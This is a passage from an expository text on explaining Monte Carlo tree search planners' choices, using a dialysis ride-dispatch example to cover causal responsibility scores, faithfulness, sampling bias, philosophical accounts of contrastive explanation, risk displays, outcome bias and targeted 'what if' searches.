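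Nashed and colleagues use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that deals with such cases. A fact is a cause of the choice if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact is true, and the planner did make the choice.
2. The other facts could be such that changing this one would change the choice.
3. As long as this fact stays as it is, giving some or all of those other facts their imagined values leaves the choice the same.

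In the clinic example, if the driver had a longer shift, Blue would be best with an early closing and Red with a later one. The early closing therefore meets the second condition. It also meets the third, because when the clinic closes early, Blue is best whether the shift is long or short. The early closing is therefore a cause, and so is the short shift. The two facts together also meet the conditions, but the stricter notion of an "actual cause" excludes any set that contains a smaller cause.

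A cause's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of facts that have to change, including the cause itself. Here that is 1/2 each for the clinic and the shift. If the clinic were the only obstacle, its responsibility would be 1. The team's algorithm, MeanRESP, averages over many imagined situations, so its scores also reflect how many alternative values of a fact would change the choice. The scores of several causes can add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the blame.

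### Four kinds of reason

Because every part of the MDP appears in the equations, the same framework can produce four kinds of explanation:

| Kind of reason | What the program examines | The dispatcher's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State features | How the choice would differ in another situation | "Red already has two passengers on board" |
| Rewards | How much each result counts | "A minute of lateness counts as much as three minutes of driving" |
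| Transitions | How likely each later event is | "Clinic patients often call around four" |
| Future values | Which later states contribute most to the action's value | "Sending Blue leaves Red free for the clinic" |

Most earlier methods covered only one row. Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations, for example, refer only to rewards.

Nashed and colleagues illustrate the four kinds with a robot on a small grid that has several goals, some hazards and places where the robot can repair itself. In one scenario, the robot is close to failing and moves left, away from the direct route to a goal. On the direct route, it would have broken down before reaching the goal. The algorithm assigns a responsibility of 0.85 to the robot's time to failure, 0.68 to its position and 0.60 to the fact that it isn't at a repair point.

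Another scenario shows how a probability can be a cause. Moving left always leads to a goal worth 80. Moving right has a 1% chance of leading to a goal worth 100, and otherwise leads to one worth 70. Among the probabilities, the algorithm identifies only that 1% as a cause, with a responsibility of 0.66. We can check this figure by hand if we ignore the small penalty for each step. If the probability were p, moving right would be worth 70 + 30p on average, which is more than 80 when p exceeds one third. So about two thirds of the possible values of p would have changed the robot's choice.

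The method can also expose a badly designed reward. When a repair loses the robot 1 point, the robot moves left partly because of a goal worth 80 points. When a repair earns 2 points instead, the robot still moves left, but the goal is no longer a cause. The robot is now heading to a repair point, where it can collect points by repairing itself over and over. A developer could not detect this change by watching only the first move.

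To find the last kind of reason, the program looks for the later states that contribute most to the value of the action. In one example, moving left gives the robot a 60% chance of heading for a goal worth −50 and a 40% chance of heading for one worth 80. The program names the goal worth 80 as the reason because it contributes more (0.4 × 80 = 32, against 0.6 × −50 = −30). A program that followed only the most probable path would show the robot heading for the −50 goal. This part of the method is a rule of thumb. It doesn't use the formal definition of a cause because changing the value of a future state directly would contradict the equations that produced it.

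All the scores depend on which alternatives the program considers. Nashed and colleagues let rewards vary between −100 and 100, and a wider range could have made another goal a cause. In dispatching, the clinic's closing time might get a high score if the program considers any hour of the day, but a low one if it considers only times between 3:30 and 4:30.

### Exact and approximate causes

To give an exact answer, the program must go through every combination of values. Eight features with ten values each have 100 million combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Rewards and transitions can involve many more variables, because each can differ for every state, action and next state. A task with only 100 states and 4 actions can have 80,000 such variables. A designer can sometimes shrink the problem by varying a general rule, such as how often clinic patients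 call, instead of thousands of separate probabilities.

Nashed and colleagues timed the exact and approximate versions of the algorithm on a laptop, using a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. They plotted the run times for two to eight features on a scale from a hundredth of a second to ten million seconds, or almost four months. The tests looked only for single-feature causes, the easiest case for the exact version.

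The approximate version tries a random sample of combinations. It never reports a false cause, but it can miss real ones. If a cause has responsibility ρ, the chance of missing it after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. This bound is below 0.1% after 10 samples for a strong cause with a responsibility of 0.5, but still about 37% after 100 samples for a weak cause with a responsibility of 0.01. Missing weak causes matters little if the explanation has room for only two or three reasons.

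These tests used policies that the program could query almost instantly. With MCTS, finding out what the planner would do in an imagined situation takes a new search. Wilbur and colleagues tried a limit of 30 seconds per search in Chattanooga, and at that rate 1,000 searches would take more than eight hours.

### When the search had a different reason

A reason can be true in the model without having affected the planner's choice. Suppose a full calculation shows that Blue is best because Red would reach the clinic late, at four o'clock. To save time, the planner's search stopped every simulation at three o'clock, so the late arrival could not affect its choice. It preferred Blue because the model also includes roadworks that would force Red into a short detour.

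The difference matters when something changes. If the clinic phones to say that all its patients have gone home, a dispatcher who was told about the clinic will expect the planner to switch to Red, but the planner will still recommend Blue.

The search may also have picked the wrong vehicle. If it picked Blue when Green is the best choice in the model, an exact causal analysis will explain why Green is best, which doesn't answer a question about Blue. The mismatch is still worth reporting because it shows that the search made a mistake.

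Building the causal model from the search itself is one way to get closer to the planner's real reasons. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) did this for a self-driving car that plans with MCTS in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*. Their program, XAVI, uses the record of one completed search: the paths other vehicles took in the simulations, the manoeuvres the car tried, and each simulation's scores for time, comfort and collisions. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, XAVI compares the scores for changing lanes with those for going straight on. It might answer that going straight on would probably have been slower, because the vehicle in front is likely to move into the lane and then turn off.

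XAVI decides which vehicle to mention by checking how the car's manoeuvres in the simulations varied with each vehicle's path. If the planner predicted only one path for a vehicle, there is nothing to compare, so that vehicle scores zero even if it was the whole reason for the manoeuvre. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that removing the vehicle and running the search again would be more robust, but note that this could take a lot of computing.

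XAVI can also attach the wrong cause to a correct prediction. In one test, the car has to turn right at a junction, and the question is what would have happened if it had gone straight on. XAVI's explanation is that the car would not have reached its goal "because vehicle 1 likely turns left." But the goal is to the right, so the car would have missed it by going straight on, whatever the other vehicle did. The paper acknowledges that the other vehicle isn't directly responsible, and that without a formal proof nobody can claim XAVI is completely faithful to the planner, partly because XAVI doesn't track how the value estimates changed during the search.

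A faithful causal model of an MCTS decision would have to include several things that are not in the MDP:

- the number of simulations and the constant c
- the default policy, and the point at which simulations stop
- the rule of thumb that decides which actions the search considers at all
- the rule that turns the results into a recommendation
- the random draws.

Any of these can be the real reason. If Red was not among the ten candidates in Chattanooga, the rule of thumb excluded it, and the clinic's hours were not the reason.

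The program would then have to change one item at a time, or several if there might be more than one sufficient reason, and repeat the search many times, as in the faithfulness test described earlier. Because chance can change the recommendation, the guarantee that MeanRESP never reports a false cause doesn't hold for MCTS. Suppose 20 searches with the present model recommend Blue 18 times. Another 20 with the clinic open late recommend it 17 times, and another 20 without the roadworks recommend it only 8 times. That is good evidence that the roadworks were the reason and the clinic wasn't. The 60 searches would take half an hour on one computer, so a developer could use this test to check a program's explanations overnight, but not during a passenger's phone call.

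Even this shows only how such searches usually decide. If the dispatcher saw one of the two searches that didn't recommend Blue, that search's choice was mainly due to chance.

### Does the user care how the planner chose?

A dispatcher could reply that none of this matters, because the decision is whether to send Blue, and a sound account of Blue's merits is enough to settle that even if the planner chose Blue by a lucky mistake. People often recommend something on a hunch and find the reasons afterwards, and their advice can still be good. Van der Waa and colleagues assume something similar when they explain an agent's behaviour by its consequences.

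For a single decision, the reply is mostly right, provided that the program assesses the merits independently. A program that only looks for points in Blue's favour will always find some, as it would for Red. It should run new simulations of both vehicles, with the same callers for each, and report the result even if Red comes out ahead. This gives only an estimate, but it takes less computing than a full search because it compares only two options.

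The reply is much weaker when the user has to judge the planner as well as the plan. A dispatcher who hears only about the plan's merits will learn a lot about clinics and traffic, but may never find out that the planner ignores everything after three o'clock. The dispatcher needs to know this to judge when to overrule the planner. A developer looking for the fault, or an official investigating why a passenger missed dialysis, also needs the reasons that actually produced the decision.

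The wording of an explanation tends to hide whether it describes the merits of a choice or what caused the planner to make it. In their user studies, Nashed and colleagues put every explanation into the form "The car did this because…", including those from rival methods that make no formal claim about causes. A fresh set of simulations can support a statement about merits, such as "With Blue, passengers should be six minutes less late in total than with Red". But "The planner chose Blue because of the clinic" is about the search, and a program shouldn't print it unless somebody has checked that the clinic made a difference in the search.

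## What should an explanation say about chance?

A second search from the same state may recommend Green instead of Blue. A developer could hide this variation by starting the random number generator from the same value every time, but the recommendation would still depend on which value the developer happened to pick.

### Is Blue's lead real?

In the running example, everyone arrived on time in 62% of Blue's 700 simulations, 58% of Green's 250 and 49% of Red's 50. If the simulations were independent, like tosses of a coin, the standard error of the gap between two vehicles would be

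√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two averages, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of simulations. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the gap. A range of about two standard errors on either side gives a 95% confidence interval:

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue over Green | 0.04 | 0.036 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
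| Blue over Red | 0.13 | 0.073 | −0.01 to 0.27 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither lead is decisive. Blue's lead over Red is more than three times its lead over Green, but it isn't much better established, because Red had only 50 simulations.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often a new search would put Green ahead of Blue. If the true gap between them were exactly 0.04, this would happen in about one search in seven. But 0.04 is an estimate, and allowing for its error raises the rate to about one in five.

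A developer could check how much the recommendation depends on chance by repeating the search. Suppose 12 of 20 searches recommend Blue and 8 recommend Green. With 20 searches, the long-run share for Blue could be from about 40% to 80%. This share also isn't the probability that Blue is the better vehicle, because if each search ran for an hour, a vehicle with even a tiny advantage would be recommended nearly every time. All 20 searches could also agree and still be wrong, for instance because the model leaves out the closed bridge.

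The calculation assumed that the simulations were independent, but in MCTS they aren't. MCTS uses the results so far to choose which vehicle to simulate next. Later simulations of Blue also use follow-up choices that did well in earlier ones, so Blue's average mixes poorly planned afternoons from early simulations with better-planned ones from later simulations.

In the Chattanooga planner, every simulation within one of the 25 trees uses the same sequence of future requests, so running 1,000 simulations per tree doesn't produce 25,000 independent samples of the afternoon. It is safer to calculate the gap between Blue and Green in each tree and treat the 25 gaps as the data. If the gaps averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be 0.15/√25 = 0.03. Comparing the vehicles within each tree also helps because both face the same requests, so an unusually busy afternoon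 counts against both.

### Averages that run low, and winners that look too good

Dependence makes the standard error unreliable and can also bias the averages. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when a program samples promising options more often, each option's average tends to be too low.

The theorem has two conditions. First, if the program would choose an option with a low average, it must also choose that option if the average were higher and nothing else changed. Second, when the program does not choose an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy rules, which always sample the option with the highest average so far, meet both conditions. So do standard rules based on upper confidence bounds, the family that includes UCT.

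The smallest case that Nie and colleagues analyse shows how the bias arises. Suppose Blue and Green would each get everyone home on time on 60% of afternoons. A planner with three simulations tries each vehicle once, then gives the third simulation to whichever did better, or to Blue if they tied. If Blue's first simulation goes badly and Green's goes well, Blue is not simulated again and its average stays at 0. If Blue's first simulation goes well, it gets another, which on average lowers its score from 1 to 0.8. An unlucky first result is therefore less likely to be corrected than a lucky one. Over many repetitions, Blue's score averages 0.528 and Green's 0.552, both below the true value of 0.6.

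The bias can be large in short searches. In one experiment, two options had true means of 1.0 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of 1. After eight samples, the bias was −0.26, about the size of the difference between the two means. In longer runs with a good sampling rule, the bias of the best option soon shrank towards zero because the program kept sampling it, but the weaker options could stay underestimated. In the dispatcher's case, this suggests that Red's 49% is more likely to be too low than Blue's 62%.

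However, the theorem is about an option and a time that are both fixed in advance. For this reason, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners. They separate three decisions that can depend on the data: which option to sample, when to stop, and which option to report. Favouring high scores when choosing what to sample biases the averages downwards, while favouring them in either of the other decisions biases the averages upwards.

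For an option picked in advance, they give an exact formula:

bias = −Cov(average, number of samples) / E[number of samples]

If an option tends to get more samples when its average is high, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. If the planner stops early after good results, the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. For example, if a planner simulates Blue until the first afternoon when everyone is on time, and Blue's true value is 0.6, the expected value of its average is about 0.77.

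As noted earlier, a planner that reports the winner's average tends to overestimate the winner's value, sometimes by a lot. If the tiny planner with three simulations recommends the vehicle with the higher average, that vehicle's average is 0.792 over many repetitions. If it instead recommends the vehicle with more simulations, the figure is 0.72. So the winner's average is too high even though each vehicle's average is too low overall.

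When all three decisions depend on the data, the net bias can be upward or downward. The algorithm lil'UCB stops once one option has received a large enough share of the samples, then reports that option. Shin and colleagues showed that, for this algorithm, the reported option's average is always biased upward. Their result doesn't establish the direction of the bias for a planner that stops after a fixed number of simulations. The results in both papers also depend on repeated samples of an option coming from the same distribution, whereas in a search tree the distribution changes as the follow-up choices improve.

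A program can avoid these biases by using one set of simulations to steer the search and another to estimate the values. Nie and colleagues tested this kind of splitting and found that it removes the bias, but with the same total number of samples the typical error usually grew, because half of the data no longer counted towards the estimate. A planner can reduce that error by running more simulations, which is easier than adding patients to a clinical trial.

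### An honest answer to "Why not Green?"

Blue is still the better guess. If the biases are small and there was no earlier reason to favour either vehicle, the figures imply a chance of roughly 13% that Green is really better, and if it is, probably by only about two percentage points. Sending Green for no particular reason would, on the planner's best estimate, mean one more afternoon in 25 with a late passenger. That is worth avoiding, but a dispatcher who knows something definite in Green's favour could easily have the better argument. A fair answer would be:

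> Everyone was on time in 62 of 100 simulated afternoons with Blue and 58 of 100 with Green. This difference is small enough that another search could reverse the order. Blue is the better guess, but a good reason to send Green would outweigh the difference.

The answer for Red should also mention that the planner tried it only 50 times. Baier and Kaisers suggest wording for this situation, in which the program explains that it thought less about one action "because it seemed less promising" and is therefore less certain about it. (Whether the program should then search that action further is a question about targeted expansion.)

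An accurate explanation about Green would name no cause, but a program that must always name one will usually find one. Suppose it compares the two branches on 20 features, such as waits at the clinic, detours and refused callers, and reports any difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. Even if the vehicles are equally good on every feature, and the features vary independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to differ. The program would then tell the dispatcher that Green keeps the clinic patients waiting, when the difference came only from unlucky draws. A program should establish that there is a real difference between the branches before it tries to explain it.

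How the program decides that two options are close also matters. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is too cautious, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. With equal standard errors, the difference becomes significant when the averages are about 2.8 standard errors apart, but the intervals don't separate until the gap is about 3.9. But "definitely worse", a phrase Baier and Kaisers's program uses, is too strong for a 95% interval, particularly if the program compares the winner with nine other candidates and the winner's average is probably too high.

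### Can anything explain why it was Blue rather than Green?

The dispatcher might accept that the choice was close and still ask why this search picked Blue rather than Green. If chance decided it, philosophers disagree about whether there is anything left to explain.

David Lewis (1986) held in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. On his account, much as on Lipton's, we answer a "rather than" question by citing something in that history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened.

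On Lewis's view, we can explain why a chance event happened, because it has causes. But we can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative, because everything that led up to it would have been the same either way. Lewis adds that the probabilities make no difference. Even if 19 out of 20 searches would pick Blue, we can't explain why this one picked Blue rather than Green.

A computer's random numbers usually follow from a starting value, so strictly speaking the search isn't a chance process in this sense. A different starting value would be a difference in the causal history, so "Because the generator started from 4,817" is a correct contrastive explanation, but the dispatcher learns nothing about Blue or Green from it. For any practical purpose the draws are chance, and the philosophers' question applies.

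In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Wesley Salmon argued that an explanation has to fit the event into the regularities of the world. For a chance event, that means giving the correct probability, "whether high, middling, or low". He rejected the older view, associated with Carl Hempel, that an explanation must show that the event was to be expected, which rules out explaining anything improbable. In one of Salmon's examples, someone draws a ball from an urn in which one ball in five is the rarer colour. If the ball is that colour, the contents of the urn and the random draw explain the result, but they don't explain why the ball wasn't the more common colour.

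Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of compromise untenable. If chance events can have explanations at all, he argues, they can have contrastive ones too. His test looks only at the cases in which one of the two outcomes happens. A factor X is relevant to why E happened rather than A if

P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

To pass Hitchcock's test, X has to change the odds between the two options. Suppose there are roadworks on Green's route. With the roadworks, 12 searches in 20 pick Blue and 8 pick Green. Without them, 6 would pick Blue and 14 would pick Green, so the roadworks pass the test.

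Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, thinks this test is too easy to pass. It treats the two outcomes alike, so the roadworks would be just as relevant if the search had picked Green. For Sober, an explanation of why E happened rather than A must describe something that helped to bring about E and prevent A, and it must make E more probable than A. So a coin's fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails, and neither does a bias towards tails.

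James Woodward (2025) goes further than Lewis in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*. He argues that probabilistic theories explain why outcomes have the probabilities they do, but never why a particular outcome occurred. An explanation should show what the result depended on, and the probabilities are the same whichever result occurs.

Here is how the five views apply to the near-tie with the roadworks:

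| View | The search picked Blue (12 in 20) | The search picked Green (8 in 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis | The causes of the choice explain it, but nothing explains why it wasn't Green | The same, with the names swapped |
| Salmon | The correct odds explain the choice, but not why it wasn't Green | The same, with the names swapped |
| Hitchcock | The roadworks help to explain "Blue rather than Green" | The roadworks are still relevant |
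| Sober | The roadworks can explain "Blue rather than Green" | Nothing about the odds explains "Green rather than Blue" |
| Woodward | Only the odds have an explanation | Only the odds have an explanation |

Sober's condition seems the most useful for a program, which must not give an equally confident "because" whichever vehicle the same procedure picks. Sober also suggests measuring the strength of such an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities. For the near-tie, the difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If 18 searches out of 20 picked Blue and the others picked Green, it would be 0.8. A program could reserve "because" for large differences and describe small ones as close calls. But it would need to know how often repeated searches pick each vehicle, which a single search can't show.

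Most dispatchers who ask "Why is Blue better than Green?" are probably asking about the vehicles, not the search. In the planner's model, each vehicle has a definite chance of getting everyone home on time, and the routes, the callers and the clinic's hours explain which chance is higher. Lewis's denial doesn't apply, because nothing about that comparison is random. But a short search can't establish which chance is higher, so the program should leave that question open rather than treat the search's pick as a fact about the vehicles and look for reasons behind it.

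Sometimes a different contrast works better. Suppose a longer search showed that Red was clearly worse than Blue and Green, which stayed level. The program could then explain why it favored Blue or Green over Red, and state that the choice between Blue and Green was nearly random.

### Telling the dispatcher about the risk

Even after an unlimited search, the afternoon's events would still be uncertain, and the dispatcher needs to understand that risk before deciding. How a program presents a risk can matter a great deal, especially when the user has to combine several numbers.

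Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, compared two ways of presenting the same information. In their best-known problem, a woman of 40 has a positive mammogram, and the reader has to work out how likely it is that she has breast cancer. The version with probabilities states that 1% of women of this age have breast cancer, that 80% of those with cancer get a positive result, and that 9.6% of those without it do too. The answer requires Bayes' theorem:

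(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The other version uses natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 get a positive result. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also get a positive result. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, again about 7.8%. The counts already include how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95.

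Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 such problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when they saw probabilities in the standard form, and in 46% when they saw frequencies. A shorter version of the problems raised these figures to 28% and 50%.

Suppose a planner warns dispatchers about late arrivals. If 5% of trips run late, and the planner warns about 80% of those and 10% of the trips that run on time, only about 30% of its warnings are correct. Many people would take a warning to mean that the trip will almost certainly be late. In natural frequencies, 50 of 1,000 trips run late and 40 of these get a warning, as do 95 of the 950 that run on time, so 40 of the 135 warnings are correct.

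The benefit should be much smaller for a single figure such as Blue's 62%, because the dispatcher doesn't have to combine it with anything. Still, "62 of 100 simulated afternoons" makes clearer than "a 62% chance" what the program counted. Raw counts would be a poor choice for a comparison, because a reader in a hurry might compare Blue's 434 successes with Green's 145.

The dispatcher also needs to know how late a passenger might be, which none of these figures shows. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) studied a similar problem in *When (ish) is My Bus?*. Phone apps usually predict a bus's arrival as a single number of minutes, which hides the risk that the bus will come early and leave without the passenger. The team reviewed earlier research, surveyed users of a transit app, and designed several displays for phone screens.

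A quantile dotplot divides a bus's predicted arrival times into equally likely portions and shows each portion as a dot above a time axis. With 20 dots, each stands for a 1 in 20 chance. If a passenger needs eight minutes to reach the stop and three dots lie to the left of the eight-minute mark, the chance of missing the bus is 3 in 20, or 15%. The passenger can find the risk by counting dots instead of judging the area under a curve.

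In a controlled experiment, people used the displays to estimate probabilities in bus scenarios. Dotplots reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of about 1.15 compared with density plots, which show the distribution as a smooth curve. People were also more confident in their estimates when they used dotplots. The gain in precision is modest, and the experiment didn't test whether people who read the risk more accurately also make better decisions.

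*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided when to catch a bus and were paid according to how well they chose. Some saw only a single predicted time, some saw a written statement of the uncertainty, and others saw one of several graphs.

People who used dotplots with 50 dots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the bus's predicted arrival time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation in each individual's payoffs of 3 percentage points, which was 4 points lower than in the group without uncertainty information. Graphs of the cumulative probability, which show the chance that the bus has arrived by each moment, did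 almost as well. Written statements did worse than both, and their results depended on which probability the statement used.

The bus riders' task and the dispatcher's both depend on when a vehicle will arrive. But the riders had only one bus to think about and could compare their own waiting time with the risk of missing it, whereas a dispatcher has to weigh several passengers against one another. The results are still a good reason to show a range of arrival times instead of one estimate, and to be careful with sentences such as "there is an 85% chance that Blue will arrive by 5:48", which draw attention to a single point in the range.

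A planner already has the data for a dotplot. After correcting for simulations in which the search tried weak later choices, it can sort the passenger's 700 simulated arrival times on Blue, divide them into 20 groups of 35, and draw a dot at the middle of each group. Red has only 50 simulations, so each of its 20 dots would represent just two or three, but the plot would look as reliable as Blue's. The dots show how much the arrival time could vary, but not how well the search has estimated that variation. The program could draw fewer dots for Red or add a note that its plot comes from a small sample.

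### When a sound decision turns out badly

Suppose the dispatcher sends Blue, and a passenger arrives at dialysis 20 minutes late. Somebody will ask whether sending Blue was a mistake, and the late arrival will probably influence the answer more than it should.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrates this bias in five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician decides to operate. Some versions of the case ended with a successful operation and others with the patient's death.

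The students rated the physician's decision as better when the operation succeeded, even though they already knew everything relevant that the physician had known. In other studies, students thought the decision-maker was more competent after a good outcome, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. The same thing happened with gambles for money, and students also thought better of the person's reasoning if the option that the person turned down would have turned out badly.

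When asked, students said that they should not take the outcome into account, but they did so anyway. Reminding people that good decisions can have bad results is therefore unlikely to be enough. A planner can also save its forecast when it makes the decision. The dispatcher could then see the actual arrival time marked on the dotplot from ten o'clock. If the mark falls among the dots, the delay was one of the possibilities that everyone had accepted. If it falls far to the right of all the dots, the forecast should be checked.

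The explanation itself can follow a pattern proposed by the philosopher Peter Railton (1978). As Lewis describes it, an explanation of a chance event has two parts. The first derives the event's probability from the laws and circumstances, and the second simply adds that the event happened. For the late passenger, a program could write:

> When you sent Blue, the planner estimated that someone would be late on 38 of 100 such afternoons, compared with about 51 of 100 if you had sent Red. At 3:10 a caller from the suburb added a stop to Blue's route, which made this passenger 20 minutes late. The planner's estimate included the chance of calls like this.

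The call from the suburb explains why the passenger was late rather than on time, because there would have been no such call on most afternoons when the passenger was punctual. It doesn't show that the decision was wrong, since nobody could have known at ten o'clock that the call would come. The program should not add that Red would have been on time. A replay of the afternoon with the actual callers might well show that, but it would be a single afternoon, and Baron and Hershey's gambles suggest that people would hold the result against the decision. If the dispatcher asks about Red, the program can give the replay's result next to the original forecast for both vehicles.

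The last sentence of the sample answer needs checking before the program prints it. If the delay came from a burst water main that the model didn't include, "bad luck" would be misleading, and somebody should ask whether the model ought to include road closures. The search might also have been at fault. A developer can check this by running a much longer search with only the information the planner had at ten o'clock. If that search clearly rates Green above Blue, recommending Blue would have been a mistake even if Blue had arrived on time.

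Outcomes are still evidence about the planner, but a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose someone is late on 38% of afternoons like this one if the planner is accurate, and on 60% if it is badly flawed. A late arrival on one afternoon is only about 1.6 times as likely if the planner is flawed. Over 20 such afternoons, an accurate planner would have late arrivals on about 8, and on 12 or more only about 4% of the time. A dispatch office that kept the forecasts and compared them with the results could find out within a few weeks whether its planner was unlucky or wrong.

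## How can a planner answer "what if?"

A dispatcher whose passenger has arrived late at dialysis may ask, "What if I had sent Red?" At ten o'clock, before any vehicle had left, the question would have been "What if I send Red?" The two sound alike but need different calculations, and a question about a closed bridge needs another one again:

| Question | What changes | What the answer has to keep |
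| --- | --- | --- |
| "What if I send Red instead?" | The action to take now | The planner's model of the afternoon |
| "What if the bridge closes?" | An assumption about the world | The vehicles and passengers as they are now |
| "What if I had sent Red at ten?" | An action in the past | The chance events that have happened since |

### Why the tree often has no answer

To say what would happen with Red, a program needs simulations of Red, but the original search ran only 50. Baier and Kaisers point out that this happens because a good search skips the futures that would show a user why an action is bad.

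Letting the same search run longer hardly helps. If the three averages stayed the same, the selection rule would give Red only about a dozen of the next 450 simulations. Red wouldn't reach 500 until the planner had run nearly 500 trillion simulations in total, because the bonus for rarely tried actions grows slowly.

Baier and Kaisers therefore want explainers to construct "the searches that could have happened". The program could respond to the chess student who found its move timid by searching again with a stronger preference for quick gains, or by asking which move the student had in mind and searching that one.

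### Searching the neglected branch

An and colleagues built this kind of targeted expansion into their explainer for dispatchers. It starts when the dispatcher picks the question "Can you tell me more about assigning the passenger to this vehicle?"

1. The program finds the node for that vehicle in the original tree.
2. It starts a new tree from that node, with the passenger already assigned to the vehicle.
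3. It runs MCTS in the new tree, so every new simulation goes to the option in question.
4. It checks the new tree and words the answer as it does for other questions.

In An and colleagues' sample answer, the planner had examined 74 new scenarios and the alternative "still wasn't the best choice overall". The passenger might arrive about 33 minutes too early, which happened in 84% of the new scenarios. A dispatcher can use that reason, but the conclusion that the alternative wasn't the best choice is harder to check, because it depends on comparing the new tree with the results for the recommended vehicle. An and colleagues don't describe this comparison, and their published procedure ends when the program has built the new tree.

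In a survey by Lu and colleagues, respondents rated answers to "what if" questions 4.08 out of 5 for showing how accurate the planner is, compared with 3.98 for "why not" answers and 3.96 for factual ones. Individual ratings varied by about a full point, so these differences mean little. The researchers also grow the search tree from the node in question, which is quicker than starting again, but they did not test that step separately.

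Now suppose the dispatcher asks about Red, and the planner runs 450 more simulations of it. Everyone is on time in 57% of these. Red's overall average is then

(50 × 0.49 + 450 × 0.57) / 500 = 0.562

Blue still leads with 0.62, but the gap has fallen from 0.13 to 0.058, so the first search overestimated Blue's lead. The evidence that Blue is better is nevertheless slightly stronger, because the new estimate of the gap is more precise. The standard error has fallen from 0.073 to about 0.029, and the 95% interval has narrowed from between −0.01 and 0.27 to between just above 0 and 0.11.

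It would be a mistake to make much of the interval now excluding zero. If the program leaves out the 50 old simulations, the gap is 0.05 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11. There is a case for leaving them out, since many of them came from the planner's first attempts at later choices. A fair answer would be:

> The first search tried Red only 50 times, so the planner has now simulated 450 more afternoons with it. Everyone was on time in 56 of every 100 afternoons with Red, up from 49, and in 62 of every 100 with Blue. Blue is still the better guess, but its lead is less than half what it was after the first search.

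### How much extra search is fair?

At a minimum, Red should get as many simulations as Blue, because the planner needs simulations to find good follow-ups to either. In the example, that means 650 more, not 450. Running new simulations of both vehicles with the same callers would be better still.

Even equal numbers of simulations may be too few to show which vehicle is better. A planner needs roughly 770 independent simulations of each vehicle to tell apart two whose true values are about 0.6 and differ by 0.05. For a difference of 0.02 it needs 4,800 of each, a total almost ten times that of the original search. When a passenger is on the phone, it makes more sense to stop early and tell the dispatcher that the two vehicles are close.

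The program should fix the number of simulations before it starts. If it stops as soon as Red overtakes Blue, or as soon as Blue looks safely ahead, the result will be biased towards whichever vehicle is leading at that point. Suppose the two vehicles are equally good, and the dispatcher asks for ten batches of simulations and checks for a significant difference after each one. Chance alone will produce one at some point about 19% of the time, instead of the usual 5% for a single check, and further batches would raise that figure.

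### When the recommendation changes

If the 450 new simulations had averaged 0.65, Red's overall average would have been 0.634, slightly ahead of Blue's. The planner would have changed its recommendation because a question prompted more simulations, without any new information from the road. The dispatcher should hear that the first search had tried Red too little to judge it, and that the two vehicles now look about equal, with Red marginally ahead.

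Baier and Kaisers warn that such cases invite hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that a result was obvious all along. The first search may still have been a sensible use of a few seconds. A developer can infer little about the planner from one reversal, but should conclude that the searches are too short if a third of such questions reversed the recommendation.

The board-game program that Baier and Kaisers built has a "think about" command that makes the planner spend extra effort on a move the player names. They note that MCTS can neglect an action for a long time just because another one "got 'luckier' in the first few times it was sampled." After the extra search, the program reports whether its choice has changed, shows the expected line of play from both searches, and compares the two moves.

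Extra simulations can also distort the recommendation if the program adds them to the old tree. With 700 extra simulations, Red would have 750 visits and Blue would have 700, so a planner that chooses the option with the most visits would switch to Red however badly those simulations went. The program therefore has to compare average results after a targeted expansion.

Asking about a later choice can also distort the averages. Baier and Kaisers want users to be able to direct the search to any point in the tree. Suppose the dispatcher asks what would happen if Blue took the passenger and then the next caller as well. That is a poor idea, and 300 forced simulations of it average 0.40. If their scores pass back up the tree in the usual way, Blue's average falls from 0.62 to 0.554. Blue then ranks below Green, which has 0.58, only because the dispatcher asked about a mistake that nobody intended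 to make. The separate tree in An and colleagues' method avoids this problem.

### Changing the assumptions

Sometimes the user accepts the options but doubts the planner's model of the world. A second command in Baier and Kaisers' program, "expect response", lets a player specify that the opponent will always answer one particular move with another. The planner then repeats the whole search under this rule and explains how the result differs. When a player can see at once that a capture is pointless because the opponent will recapture, the command can save a lot of time, since the search doesn't have to find that reply.

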